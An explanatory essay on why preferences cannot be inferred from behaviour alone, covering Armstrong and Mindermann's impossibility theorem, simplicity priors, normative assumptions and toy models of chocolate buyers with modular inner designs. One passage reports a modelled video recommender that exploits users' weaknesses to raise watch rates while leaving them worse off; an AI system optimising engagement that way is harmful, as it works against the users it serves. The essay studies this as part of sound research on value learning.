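# Same behaviour, different verdict: how an agent's inner design decides what counts as its preference or its bias, and why value inference assumes human-likeness

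## Behaviour, preference and bias: why watching an agent is not enough

Value inference tries to work out what an agent wants from evidence about it, usually the choices it makes. Economists have done this since the 1940s under the name of revealed preference. If a shopper takes pears when apples cost the same, they infer that the shopper prefers pears. The corresponding field in machine learning, inverse reinforcement learning, dates from 2000. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a program to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible, while inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for the reward behind it. Both approaches run into trouble because people make mistakes, and to an observer a mistake can look exactly like a wish for something else. Whether an act expresses a preference or shows a bias seems to depend on what goes on inside the agent, which an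 observer mostly cannot see.

The usual solution is to assume that the agent is rational. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) find that the two traditions use very similar mathematics. Both assume that people's choices over time maximise an expected reward, with some randomness. In one case they survey, a team fitted a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Imitating past behaviour cannot answer every question, as another of their cases shows. Denmark has taxed new cars heavily for so long, and with so little variation, that past sales cannot show what a lower tax would do. Economists who had estimated what Danish car owners want could simulate a lower tax and work out who would be better off. Answering questions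 about welfare requires knowing people's preferences, so if the estimated preferences rest on a false assumption about rationality, the answers will be wrong too.

Suppose a woman always takes tea when offered tea or coffee. She may like tea and be good at choosing what she likes. She may love coffee but be perfectly anti-rational, always choosing what she wants least. Or she may have no preference and take the tea by reflex. All three explanations predict the same behaviour, however long we watch, so we can't infer her preference from her choices without assuming something about how she makes them.

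Four terms describe the parts of this example. Her *policy* is the full map from situations to actions, including situations that never arise. It therefore covers everything an outside observer could ever see her do. Her *reward function* expresses her preferences as numbers. Her *planner* is whatever turns the reward function into the policy, including both her rationality and her lapses. A *bias* is a systematic way in which the planner fails to maximize the reward function. The tea lover and the anti-rational coffee lover have identical policies, even though the tea lover has no bias and the coffee lover has an enormous one.

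Asking her what she prefers does not settle the matter, because her answer is another action and so already part of her policy. An anti-rational coffee lover acts against her own preferences, so if she wants people to know she loves coffee, she will insist that she loves tea.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, gave this problem its standard form. The agent lives in a world with finitely many states and actions. A reward function R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each state, a policy π picks an action in each state, and a planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy. The pair (p, R) is *compatible* with π when p(R) = π, meaning that an agent with that planner and that reward function would behave exactly as the observed agent does. Armstrong and Mindermann also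 assume that the observer knows π perfectly, so further watching could not help.

The basic result is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. For any policy π and reward function R, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π, so the pair (p, R) is compatible with π.

Nobody believes that people have such planners, but that disbelief can't come from the behaviour, which fits the absurd planner perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the situation to Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone, because what a person wants does not follow from what they do without some premise about how wanting leads to doing. If we assume the woman is rational, we can infer that she likes tea at least as much as coffee, and if we assume she is anti-rational, we can infer that she likes it no more than coffee. Her behaviour restricts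 which planners can be paired with which rewards, but it doesn't rule out any reward unless we assume something about her planner.

Specialists have long known of a milder ambiguity that remains even when the observer knows the planner. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes it for agents that are rational apart from a known kind of noise. For any function Φ of the state, adding Φ(s) − βE[Φ(s′)] to the reward shifts the long-run value of every option open in a state by the same amount, so the ranking of the options and the agent's behaviour stay the same. Here s is the present state, s′ is the next one, E is an average over possible next states, and β is the weight the agent gives to the future. The observer cannot tell these rewards apart, however much data they collect. This matters mainly when they want to apply the estimated reward to a world that works differently.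 Unlike the ambiguity about planners, it does not make a tea lover look like a coffee lover.

To see how much harm could follow, suppose a robot has watched the woman and now serves her in another kitchen. The *regret* of the robot's policy is the difference between the reward the best possible policy would get under her true reward function and the reward the robot's policy gets. Let R be the reward function with the largest gap between its best and worst policies, and let V\*(R) be the best value any policy can reach under R. If the robot's policy has value V under R, it has value −V under the opposite reward function, −R. Its regret is therefore V\*(R) − V under R and V\*(−R) + V under −R. These add up to V\*(R) + V\*(−R), which is the largest regret any policy could incur. So whichever policy the robot follows, at least one of its two regrets is at least half that maximum.

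Suppose a robot serves her a single cup, and one drink is worth 1 to her and the other −1. A robot that always serves tea risks a regret of 2, the maximum. A robot that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1, and no robot can guarantee less. Watching her for years does not lower this figure, because her behaviour is consistent with both reward functions.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved this bound in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), before it was applied to human preferences. Their proof concerned a machine that sees its reward through a channel that may distort the signal. In their example, a household robot reads high rewards whenever it stands in the shower. The water may have corrupted the reading, or the shower reward may be correct and the reward for baking cakes corrupt. They called the result unsurprising, since without limits on the possible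 corruption there is no connection between the signal and the true reward, and took it as a reason to state precisely what the connection is. A NeurIPS referee stressed this precedent in the published reviews of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), the conference version of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper. The referee held that an unknown planner plays the same part as an unknown corruption, that the step from one to the other was short, and that the paper's real novelty was its treatment of simplicity.

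### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Theorems of this kind are called "no free lunch" theorems, and they rarely matter in practice. Without assumptions, no learning method beats any other, but a mild preference for simple hypotheses is normally enough. The same preference looks promising here. Pairing a planner that ignores its input with an elaborate reward function that has no effect is a needlessly complex explanation, so Occam's razor should rule it out.

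It does remove it, and what it leaves is no better. Measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, the quantity that theorists call Kolmogorov complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three pairs that are compatible with any policy π and that nobody would accept as an account of a human being:

- The *indifferent* pair joins the planner that always returns π to a reward function that is zero everywhere. The woman wants nothing, and drinks tea.
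- The *greedy* pair has a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward in each state, and a reward function that gives 1 to whatever π prescribes and 0 to everything else. She wants to do precisely what she does, so nothing she does can be a mistake.
- The *anti-greedy* pair reverses both signs. What π prescribes earns −1, everything else earns 0, and the planner takes the action with the lowest reward. Everything she does is a mistake.

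All of these are almost as simple as the simplest compatible pair, which we can say needs n bits. Running that pair's planner on its reward function produces π, and a few extra lines of code, such as "ignore the reward and return π" or "give 1 if the action matches π", then build any of the degenerate pairs. If those lines need at most c bits, each degenerate pair needs at most n + c. No compatible pair needs fewer than n, so the degenerate pairs are within c bits of the minimum.

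The same reasoning applies when the planner and the reward are both negated. If −p is the planner that does with R what p does with −R, then (−p, −R) yields the same policy as (p, R). Armstrong observes in an informal version of the proof, in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, that the two pairs differ by a couple of minus signs. Simplicity is therefore almost no help in determining whether a person wants something or its opposite.

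The argument works only if those extra lines are short in the programming language used. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if turning a compatible pair into a degenerate one, or into its mirror image, adds at most c bits. The proof would show little in a language rigged so that a minus sign takes a million characters, but in ordinary languages it takes one. The two leave it to intuition how low c must be. A strict simplicity prior halves a pair's probability for each additional bit, so a difference of ten bits means odds of about a thousand to one. Even when c is small, then, the razor can strongly favour one pair, but perhaps only because of a detail of the language, which is a poor reason to believe anything about a person's wishes.

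Beyond what they prove, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the decomposition people would find reasonable is clearly more complex than the degenerate ones. A reasonable decomposition has to specify where a person errs, and by how much, in every situation. People's judgements about this vary. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choices between gambles, and that some changed sides after hearing an argument. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour without agreeing on one.

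These considerations are weaker than the proof. A reasonable pair is complicated, but the conjecture requires it to be more complicated than something else that generates the same behaviour. Human behaviour is complicated too, and real wants and real failings might be the simplest way to generate it. The best argument for the conjecture is that a reasonable pair yields both the behaviour and a detailed list of errors. If no short computation can extract that list from the behaviour, the pair must be appreciably more complex than the behaviour alone. Nobody has found such a computation, which is some evidence that none exists.

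The NeurIPS referee who had questioned the novelty also criticised this point. The conference version of the theorem assumed that the information about bias exceeded five times a constant C, and the referee thought the five was contrived to make the proof work. If C is large, the theorem also guarantees little, because the number of pairs that count as "among the simplest" grows exponentially with C. After the authors replied, the referee found their defence of the assumption convincing and raised the paper's score. Another referee complained that the paper involved no human subjects and that existing methods perform well enough despite a well-known ambiguity. That complaint is fair when the aim is to copy a competent driver, but less so when the aim is to help someone who is making a mistake.

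Other measures of simplicity do not obviously make Occam's razor sufficient. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones does not count against the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as π itself. Requiring a simple reward function favours the indifferent pair, whose reward function is zero, while requiring a simple planner favours the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but one can get around this by dividing the states into two groups and using the indifferent recipe in one and the greedy recipe in the other. Rohin Shah, who edited the series in which Armstrong's informal version appeared, thought the proof suggestive but cautioned that it concerns Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly carry over to every technique by which machine learning favours simple models.

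Physics can also have rival theories that no observation could separate, but the choice between them need not matter in practice. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* illustrates this with a joke theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. An engineer can use either theory and build the same satellite. Two accounts of a person's preferences may also agree on every prediction, but a machine that sets out to satisfy those preferences will act differently depending on which account it uses. A commenter on the essay gives the example that people drink coffee out of weakness and would rather not, or alternatively that they would be happy on heroin and are mistaken not to try it. With suitable planners attached, both accounts match what people do.

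Gorman and Armstrong (2022) quantify the difference between preference and bias with a model of a video recommendation system in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*. Each video has five features that bear on what a user enjoys, such as genre, and five that exploit the user's weaknesses, such as cliff-hangers. The probability that the user watches to the end is exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²), where Δ_R measures how far the video is from the user's tastes and Δ_p how far it is from the user's weaknesses. The formula is symmetric, so swapping the labels "taste" and "weakness" changes no viewing probability, and a record of what users watch cannot show which set of features is which. Yet a system that knew both sets and picked the video the user was most likely to finish got about 77 per cent of its videos watched and left users with a reward of around −2.4, on a scale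 where zero is the value of doing something else instead. A system that picked by taste alone got 46 per cent watched and left users with a reward of around +3.

### What the observer has to add

Armstrong later recast the whole argument in terms of information. In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, the claim is that a person's preferences and biases together contain more information than the person's full policy does, so that nobody can read them off the policy. Gorman and Armstrong write this as H(R, p) > H(π), where H is entropy, a measure in bits of how uncertain an observer is. The inequality follows from the set-up. The pair determines the policy, so whoever knows the pair knows the policy, and the uncertainty about the pair is the uncertainty about the policy plus whatever remains once the policy is known:

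H(R, p) = H(π) + H(R, p | π).

In the tea drinker's case, suppose the tea lover, the anti-rational coffee lover and the woman who acts purely on reflex are equally likely, and all take tea. Then H(π) is zero and the last term is log₂ 3, about 1.6 bits, which no amount of observation can reduce.

A commenter objected that human behaviour is full of detail that has nothing to do with anyone's wishes, so an account in terms of beliefs and preferences should simplify behaviour, not add to it. The reply was that a far simpler account of all behaviour exists, in which people are always fully rational and always do what they want, and that any account with real biases has to add to it. The equation shows that a gap exists, but the conjecture about complexity concerns how large that gap is for human beings, which the equation doesn't show.

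Only a *normative assumption* can fill this gap, meaning an assumption about an agent's preferences or rationality that no observation can supply. Gorman and Armstrong give obvious-sounding examples. One is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and is not enjoying it. Another is that moral values matter more than tastes in food. They suspect that programmers often write such assumptions into their systems without noticing, when they correct "obvious" errors or label data. They say that learning human values has to be "at least semi-supervised", with normative assumptions as the labels.

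The no-free-lunch theorem applies to human observers as well as machines, yet people routinely judge one another's wishes and errors, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation. Many of these assumptions belong to theory of mind, the set of models people use to attribute beliefs, wishes and errors to one another. One of these shared assumptions, usually unstated, is that the agent being observed has the inner design that people take humans to have.

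A reader of Armstrong's informal essay thought a handful of obvious assumptions would be enough to infer preferences from behaviour. That morning the reader had picked up a kitchen knife and made a sandwich, when stabbing oneself was also possible, and took this as ruling out the anti-rational theory that people always do what they least want. Armstrong answered that any particular bad reward function is easy to exclude, using about one bit of information, but that a great many others remain, and excluding them all is in effect writing out the right one by hand. The sandwich also counts against the anti-rational theory only if we already assume that the reader did not want to be stabbed.

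A formula can contain unstated normative assumptions. Suppose the woman takes tea on nine days out of ten and coffee on the tenth. Economics and machine learning both commonly describe such behaviour with the softmax rule, which makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(Q/σ), where Q is the action's long-run value and σ sets the amount of randomness. Under this rule, odds of nine to one mean that tea's value exceeds coffee's by about 2.2σ. Economists derive the rule from an agent who never errs but whose tastes receive small daily shocks that she knows about and the analyst cannot see, so on the tenth day she really does want coffee. In machine learning the rule often stands for a "noisily rational" agent, who wants tea on the tenth day but chooses coffee by mistake. Rawat and Rust show that the economists' choice probabilities are identical to those of the softmax rule in reinforcement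 learning, so we cannot tell from a record of her drinks which reading is correct. A waiter who could foresee the tenth day would bring her coffee on the economists' reading and tea on the machine-learning one.

Researchers can prove theorems about inferring an agent's reward once they state an assumption about its planner. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) drop the usual premise that the observed agent is already close to optimal and study one that is still learning. They assume either that its average shortfall shrinks to zero over time or that its behaviour converges on an optimal softmax policy. In each setting, they prove guarantees for some methods of inferring the agent's reward, or else prove that no guarantee is possible. Practical programs that infer people's wishes from their flawed choices also rely on assumptions about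 the planner, since they consider only a short list of permitted planners.

### Looking inside

All these arguments treat the agent as only its policy. They are based on a principle called *algorithmic equivalence*, under which two programs with the same inputs and outputs count as the same program. Under this principle, the tea lover and the anti-rational coffee lover are the same agent, so the question of which one is making a mistake has no answer.

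*Beyond algorithmic equivalence* proposes giving up the principle and looking at the agent's inner design, through source code, a diagram of modules or a brain scan. Two chocolate buyers who pay identical prices might then deserve different verdicts, depending on where an irrelevant number enters each buyer's calculation. A commenter doubted that this adds anything, because internal differences always seem to show up in behaviour if one tries enough inputs, and a difference that never showed up would hardly matter. According to the reply, this is true for tidy diagrams, and perhaps for a superintelligence able to examine every counterfactual, but not for a messy system and an observer with limited time. On that view, a brain scan may be worth having even if it only reveals sooner what endless experiments would eventually reveal.

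According to the essay, the theorem still holds when planners are replaced with algorithms. Many different algorithms can turn the same rewards into the same policies, so the observer has a longer list of candidates, which still includes an algorithm that ignores its reward. Armstrong's informal version describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses a second button until the outsider uses the switch again. That is its complete program, yet an observer who has read every line can still defend any of three interpretations: the agent wants to press the first button, and the switch overrides its will, like coercive brain surgery; it always wanted to press the second, and the switch frees it from a tiresome obligation; or it is rational throughout, and the switch changes what it enjoys.

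People have far more internal structure to reason from than a two-button machine does. Does looking inside an agent reveal what its behaviour doesn't, or does someone still have to assume it?

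## Two chocolate buyers who pay the same prices for different reasons

In 2019 Armstrong built a small model to show how much an observer can learn from an agent's inner design. The agent, H, is a much simplified human who prices a bar of chocolate. In scenario I, H watches a film scene in which someone wonders what to pay for a bar and spins a wheel, which gives either £0.01 or £100. H then prices the same bar at £1 if the wheel gave £0.01 and £3 if it gave £100. In scenario II, H watches a scene in which someone eats a bar, which shows whether it has nuts in it. H then prices the same bar at £1 without nuts and £3 with them.

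Most people would judge these two price rises differently. The wheel has nothing to do with chocolate, so H seems to be *anchoring*, a mistake in which an irrelevant number shifts a person's estimate towards it. Nuts are part of the bar, so H seems simply to like them. Yet in both cases, one detail of a film changes and H pays £2 more.

### What the modeller passes on

H has two modules. The *modeller*, M, works out what matters in a situation, and the *assessor*, A, puts a price on it. Each purchase takes four steps:

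1. The film m and the question q, which asks what a bar of chocolate is worth, reach both M and A.
2. M sends A a message containing the variables it treats as important.
3. A sends a price back to M.
4. M announces that price.

In scenario I, M's message contains only the question. A replies with £1 or £3 depending on the wheel, which it has information about only because it received the film directly at step 1. In scenario II, the message also contains a variable n, which is 1 if the bar has nuts and 0 if it doesn't. A replies with £3 if n is 1 and £1 if n is 0.

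To tell preferences from biases using these messages, Armstrong adds a normative assumption, α, that key variables M does not pass on are irrelevant to the agent's reward function. The wheel changes the price although M never passes it on, so under α it is irrelevant to what H wants, and its effect on the price is a bias. M does pass on information about the nuts, so Armstrong concludes that the taste for nuts is likely a preference.

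Armstrong has to say "likely" because α can remove a variable from the reward function but can't add one. M might pass on things that H does not care about. To infer "H wants nuts" from "M passes on the nuts", we therefore need a second normative assumption. A natural default is that anything that affects the price counts as a preference unless α excludes it.

Armstrong describes another agent, H′, which pays the same prices. In scenario II, the modeller of H′ passes on only the question, and the nuts affect the price because A has seen the film for itself. In scenario I, the modeller passes on the question and a variable recording whether the bar in the film cost £0.01 or £100.

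| | H | H′ |
|---|---|---|
| Price after the wheel gives £0.01 or £100 | £1 or £3 | £1 or £3 |
| Price without nuts or with nuts | £1 or £3 | £1 or £3 |
| M's message in scenario I | the question | the question and the wheel's number |
| M's message in scenario II | the question and whether there are nuts | the question |
| The number, under α | bias | preference |
| The nuts, under α | preference | bias |

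Armstrong accepts the strange verdict on H′ but denies that H′ is human. The reason, given in *Humans interpreting humans*, is that a person's guess about what a human would want is right for H and wrong for H′. An observer who saw only the prices and assumed that the buyer had a human design would describe H′ as a nut lover with an anchoring problem and be wrong on both counts. A shopping assistant that helped H by adding nuts and hiding the wheel would deprive H′ of the only thing it cares about and leave it overpaying for nuts.

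Without the labels, the two agents have the same diagram. In each, one detail travels through M's message and another reaches A only through the film. The agents differ in what the message is about, so Armstrong has to stipulate that the labels are well grounded, meaning that the module called a modeller does model the situation and n does stand for nuts. An engineer who found a single bit travelling from one module to another, but did not know what it represented, could not tell which of the two buyers they were examining.

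### Where the number enters

An earlier model of Armstrong's, in *Beyond algorithmic equivalence*, divides the buyer up more finely and judges it by a different rule. The agent hears a random whole number n between 0 and 99 and then prices an object X, which might be wine, a book, chocolates, a keyboard or a trackball. The price is

¾V(X) + ¼n,

where V(X) is a valuation that does not depend on n. If a box of chocolates is worth £20 to the agent, it offers £17 after hearing 8 and £35 after hearing 80.

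The agent values an object by averaging the outputs of three modules. Need tracks how much the person needs the object, Emo tracks how the person feels on seeing it, and Sim compares it with similar objects. Armstrong considers four ways of wiring n into this system, all of which give the same prices. In two of the wirings, n feeds into Sim and Need. A random number has no bearing on how much anyone needs a keyboard or on what similar keyboards are worth, so Armstrong treats its contribution as error and calls the anchoring a bias. In another wiring, n feeds into Emo. Something a person has just heard could plausibly, at least on the surface, affect their feelings, as a scream certainly would. If people did enjoy naming prices close to recent numbers, n would enter through Emo, so this wiring is weak evidence that the anchoring is a preference. Armstrong regards the remaining wiring as uninformative.

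A reader asked whether this meant that Emo is the agent's true utility function. Armstrong replied that it did not, because Emo stands for short-term feelings. The evidence from the Emo wiring is weak because such feelings are part of what people want but also lead them to buy things they regret.

Even when we know a buyer's inner design completely, assumption α and the 2018 rule about modules can give different verdicts, so we still have to choose between them. Suppose a buyer hears a scream in the film and offers less for the chocolate. The scream reached the assessor directly and upset the buyer, while the modeller passed on only the question. Under α the lower price shows a bias, because the modeller left the scream out, but under the 2018 rule it looks more like a preference, because the scream lowered the price through the buyer's feelings.

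The 2018 rule also depends heavily on names. Relabelling Emo as Sim would turn a possible preference into a bias without changing any connections. Armstrong's answer is that an analyst must first find the natural way to divide the system into modules, then name each one by what it does in other circumstances. A module that always retrieves memories of similar objects would therefore be called Sim. The idea has some basis, since neuroscientists have divided parts of the brain into functional modules. But the brain is much less tidy than the diagram, and human anchoring is less tidy too. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* points out that the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, which a uniform weight of one quarter can't reproduce.

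### A number, a rude seller and a bad taste

Armstrong chose anchoring as the test case because people agree on how to judge it. *Three anchorings* compares three experiments in which one detail changes how much people will pay for chocolates. In the first, buyers think of the last two digits of their social security number before naming a price. Almost everyone calls the influence of those digits a bias, and nobody argues that people really value naming prices close to numbers they have just heard. In the second, the seller is either normally polite or very rude, and Armstrong expects people to pay the rude seller less. People should disagree about whether this is a bias or a preference, since rudeness does not change the chocolate but may be a fair reason not to reward someone. In the third, one batch is delicious and the other disgusting, and almost everyone should agree that the difference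 in price reflects a preference. Armstrong reports no experiments on the seller or the taste, but is confident about how they would turn out.

These shared judgements can be used to test a rule. If buyers are built like H, α matches them on the digits and the taste. Its answer on the rude seller depends on the buyer. If a buyer thinks "I'm not giving that man £3", their modeller passes on the rudeness, so α allows that this may be a preference. If a buyer offers less without registering the rudeness, α counts it as a bias. This seems a reasonable way to divide the case, and people may disagree about it because they are picturing different buyers.

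A commenter suggested that a seller who is that rude and still in business may have excellent chocolate. A buyer who paid more because of the rudeness would then be acting on a belief about quality, which is neither a taste nor a mistake. Armstrong doubted that people in an experiment would reason that way. The number has to be random to rule out a similar inference, since a buyer could learn something about the chocolate from a price chosen by a knowledgeable shopkeeper but not from one chosen by spinning a wheel.

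### Six accounts of one bidder

In 2021 Armstrong used chocolate again in *Toy model of preference bias and extra information*, where tastes, numbers and words all affect the price a bidder offers. The bidder takes part in a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid exactly what the chocolate is worth to you. The bidder values one kind of chocolate at €40 and the other at €30. The auctioneer mentions either 60 or 0 at random and then announces milk chocolate as "sweet" or dark chocolate as "sour". Hearing 60 raises the bid by €10, and hearing 0 lowers it by €10. A bidder who prefers milk chocolate therefore offers €50 or €30 for the "sweet" bar and €40 or €20 for the "sour" one.

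The number might move the bid because the bidder is prone to anchoring, or because the bidder enjoys naming a price close to a number just heard and would pay €10 for the pleasure. The words might matter as well. Suppose "sweet" sounds nice and adds €10 to any bid, while "sour" sounds unpleasant and takes €10 off. A bidder who really prefers dark chocolate would then offer 30 + 10 = €40 for milk and 40 − 10 = €30 for dark, before the number has its effect, which is exactly what a milk lover indifferent to words would offer. Like the number, the words may work as a bias or may change how much the person enjoys the chocolate. Six accounts produce the same bids:

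| Preferred chocolate | Why the number moves the bid | Why the words move the bid |
|---|---|---|
| milk | enjoyment | they don't |
| milk | bias | they don't |
| dark | enjoyment | bias |
| dark | bias | bias |
| dark | enjoyment | enjoyment |
| dark | bias | enjoyment |

If the six are equally likely, choosing between them takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of information that the bids do not contain. The six also call for different treatment. The milk lovers should get milk chocolate, and those who prefer dark and have a bias about words should get dark chocolate, whatever it is called. Those whose enjoyment depends on the words should also get dark chocolate, but under a better name than "sour".

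We could run more experiments, such as calling the dark chocolate "savoury" or letting the bidder choose which number the auctioneer mentions. Armstrong works through the second idea. A rational bidder who enjoys matching numbers would choose 0, since that makes a low bid pleasant. A bidder with an anchoring bias would choose their own valuation to cancel the effect, or a random number if unaware of it. If the bidder chooses their own valuation, we can still call them fully rational by adding another reward, for choosing numbers close to one's real valuation when asked. But this extra reward looks contrived, and most people would conclude that the bidder has a bias.

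Armstrong argues that the patch looks contrived only to someone who already knows a good deal about people. The experimenter assumes that people want money, are fairly efficient at getting it, and either know about anchoring and try to counteract it or believe the number is irrelevant. The "savoury" experiment likewise depends on knowing which words sound pleasant. The experiments work because these assumptions are true of humans. A machine without them would have no reason to find the patch contrived, because full rationality would still be the simpler account of behaviour as a whole.

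Looking inside the bidder helps less than it did with H. If the bidder has a modeller and an assessor, we can use α to judge whether the number's influence is a bias by checking whether the modeller passes the number on. The word "sweet" is harder, because it both identifies the chocolate and makes it sound nice. If the modeller passes on the word, the assessor receives both the information and the pleasant sound, so we can't use α to separate a taste for milk chocolate from a weakness for pleasant words. If the modeller translated "sweet" into a neutral code for milk chocolate before sending it, the pleasant sound's influence would count as a bias under α. The verdict then depends on how finely the modeller's messages describe the world, which α does not specify.

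*Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests a simple way to supply the assumptions that the experimenter takes for granted. A machine that already understood human concepts might need only a single instruction to read a collection of psychology research and treat it as roughly true. When a reader asked whether this would yield the right assumptions, the reply was that it would not, but that it would probably come much closer than other approaches and might be refined until it worked.

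### Asking the buyers why

H and H′ behave identically partly because all they do in Armstrong's example is name prices. Suppose someone asks each of them why it offered £3, and the modeller answers by listing the variables it passed on. After the wheel, H would mention only the chocolate, while H′ would mention the £100. After the film about nuts, H would mention nuts and H′ would not. Answers are part of an agent's policy, so the two policies would then differ. A designer could make them match again by giving H′ a separate module for talking, which praises nuts and leaves out the wheel, so that both agents give the human explanation.

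Something similar may happen in people. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* describes the original experiment on *choice blindness*, in which participants chose the more attractive face in each of 15 pairs of photographs. They then had to explain their choices with the chosen photograph in front of them. For three pairs, the researchers used a card trick to show them the face they had rejected. Participants noticed at once in only 13 per cent of these trials, and many of those who didn't notice gave reasons for a choice they had never made. *Magic on the Menu* recounts a version in which supermarket customers tasted two jams, picked one, and explained what they liked about it while tasting again. The experimenters had turned the double-ended jars upside down, so the second taste was of the jam the customers had rejected.

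*Restoring sight in choice blindness* disputes the usual conclusion, arguing from behaviour and pupil measurements that many participants do notice the swap. Noticing a swap and reporting it are separate steps, and people who remember their choice only vaguely may accept the wrong option and find reasons for it. This account credits people with more self-knowledge, but it does not make their explanations more reliable, because someone who notices the swap and still defends the wrong face is giving reasons that had no part in the original choice.

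If H and H′ gave different answers, those answers would be new evidence, but we would still have to decide whether to believe them. *Normative assumptions* treats the claim that people describe their own reward accurately as another normative assumption. That assumption is sensible for most shoppers, but it gives the wrong answer for an H′ with a talking module.

### Unnoticed tastes and open prejudices

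α also has trouble with ordinary buyers. Imagine someone who pays more for chocolate with a pinch of salt in it but has never noticed the salt. The assessor responds to it and the modeller never mentions it, so under α the salt is irrelevant to what this person wants, and paying extra for it is a bias. That seems wrong, because the salt makes the chocolate taste better to them. A defender of α could say that the modeller does pass on a summary, "this tastes good", which includes the effect of the salt. But H's modeller might pass on a summary too, such as "this seems expensive", and that would include the effect of the wheel. Rescuing the salt in this way risks rescuing the anchor along with it. To prevent that, we would need to say which summaries count, and the natural way to do so is to say which feelings reflect real preferences, which is what α was meant to tell us.

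A buyer who openly offers less because of the seller's accent poses the opposite problem. The modeller passes the accent on, so α does not exclude it, and under the default premise it counts as a preference. If the buyer is content with this attitude, the verdict may be correct. The attitude is unjust to the seller, but that does not mean the buyer is failing to pursue their own reward. If the buyer is ashamed of the attitude and wishes it would go away, the verdict looks much worse. That wish does not affect α, which depends only on whether the modeller passed the variable on.

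Part of the difficulty is that "bias" covers very different things. *What are biases anyway* sorts them by *type signature*, a programmer's term for the kind of object something is and what it acts on. Preferences are fairly uniform in this respect. They are either comparisons ("x is better than y") or numerical values, and preferences about one's own preferences have much the same form. Biases are not uniform at all:

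| Bias | What happens | What kind of thing it is |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded rationality | The agent works out only the consequences it can compute in reasonable time | A replacement for part of the process that predicts consequences |
| Noisy rationality | The agent chooses partly at random, favouring actions with higher expected reward | A replacement for part of the process that selects actions |
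| Availability bias | The agent gives some relevant information too much weight | A change in how the agent uses what it knows |
| Anchoring | A number pulls an estimate towards itself | The same as a preference, or a flaw in a rule of thumb |
| Prejudice | The agent reacts instinctively in a way it does not endorse | The same as a preference |
| Akrasia, or weakness of will | Short-term wishes gain weight over long-term ones | A change of weights within the reward function |
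| Endorsed preference | A wish the agent approves of conflicts with its other wishes and loses when the agent reconciles them | The same as an endorsed preference |
| Priming | An earlier cue makes some aspects of a decision stand out | A change in the salience of parts of the decision process |
| Feedback loop | A recommender system feeds people what they agree with until their views become extreme | A change in preferences |

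α suits biases in which something irrelevant slips past the modeller. It does not help with akrasia. A dieter who buys the bar may have considered both tonight's pleasure and next month's weight, so the modeller passed on everything relevant and the fault, if there is one, lies in the weights. Noisy choice has no variable for the modeller to leave out. Prejudice and some anchoring have the same form as preferences, so no analysis of form alone will separate them.

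Armstrong and Mindermann's planner can contain any of these biases, but their definition of bias presupposes a reward function. Some theories instead define preferences by the absence of bias. *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron*, for instance, defines a person's preferences as the choices they would make with complete information, unlimited mental ability and full self-control. It is circular to define preferences as what remains after removing biases and also define biases as departures from preferences.

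### More inputs, more algorithms

In a discussion of Armstrong's four wirings, the commenter who believed that inner differences always show up under enough varied inputs asked for a concrete example of a difference that no outsider could detect. The wirings are an example in a narrow sense. All four give ¾V(X) + ¼n for every object and every number, so no series of prices will distinguish them. An outsider would have to ask about something else, such as how badly the agent needs a keyboard just after hearing the number 80. The answer might shift if n feeds into Need. Armstrong replied that a few almost irrelevant cross-connections between the modules would make such differences much harder to detect.

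The commenter has a stronger case than this exchange suggests. Armstrong names modules by what they do in other circumstances. If Emo and Sim did different things elsewhere and those differences affected the agent's actions, an outside observer could find them by asking the right questions. If the differences never affected its actions, it becomes less clear why we should call one module emotion and the other comparison. The only differences left would be in internal activity that never affects behaviour, such as retrieving a memory that changes nothing. Armstrong gives an extreme case, in which a program runs a self-contained world without any effect on its output. Algorithmic equivalence would make that world irrelevant, but someone who cares about its inhabitants would disagree. Less is at stake with a chocolate buyer, but looking inside still allows a test that isolates the modeller's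 message, which no film or question could do. An engineer with access to H could play the film without nuts, change n from 0 to 1 in that message, and watch the price rise to £3.

The no-free-lunch theorem still applies when an observer has complete access to H, because the planner that ignores its reward can be written as a program too. Seeing H's actual program does not settle what H wants, since the program turns films and questions into prices and no part of it is labelled "reward function". The observer can say that H wants chocolate and nuts and the wheel interferes, that H also wants prices to match the wheel and is fully rational, or that H wants nothing and M and A are merely machinery for producing prices. All these descriptions fit the same two modules and the same messages. Knowing the inner design gives the observer more facts to apply an assumption to, but the observer still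 has to choose the assumption. Someone who trusted gut feelings and thought of deliberation as a source of excuses might reverse α and hold that whatever the modeller passes on is irrelevant to reward. With the same default premise as before, H would then prefer high numbers and be biased towards nuts.

Armstrong hoped to need only fairly light assumptions about inner design. A rigorous version would divide any algorithm into modules, identify contributions such as n's effect on Sim and Need as noise, and assign that noise to the planner. Armstrong admitted this was philosophically unsatisfactory, because the only reason offered was that it gave the right answer in one case.

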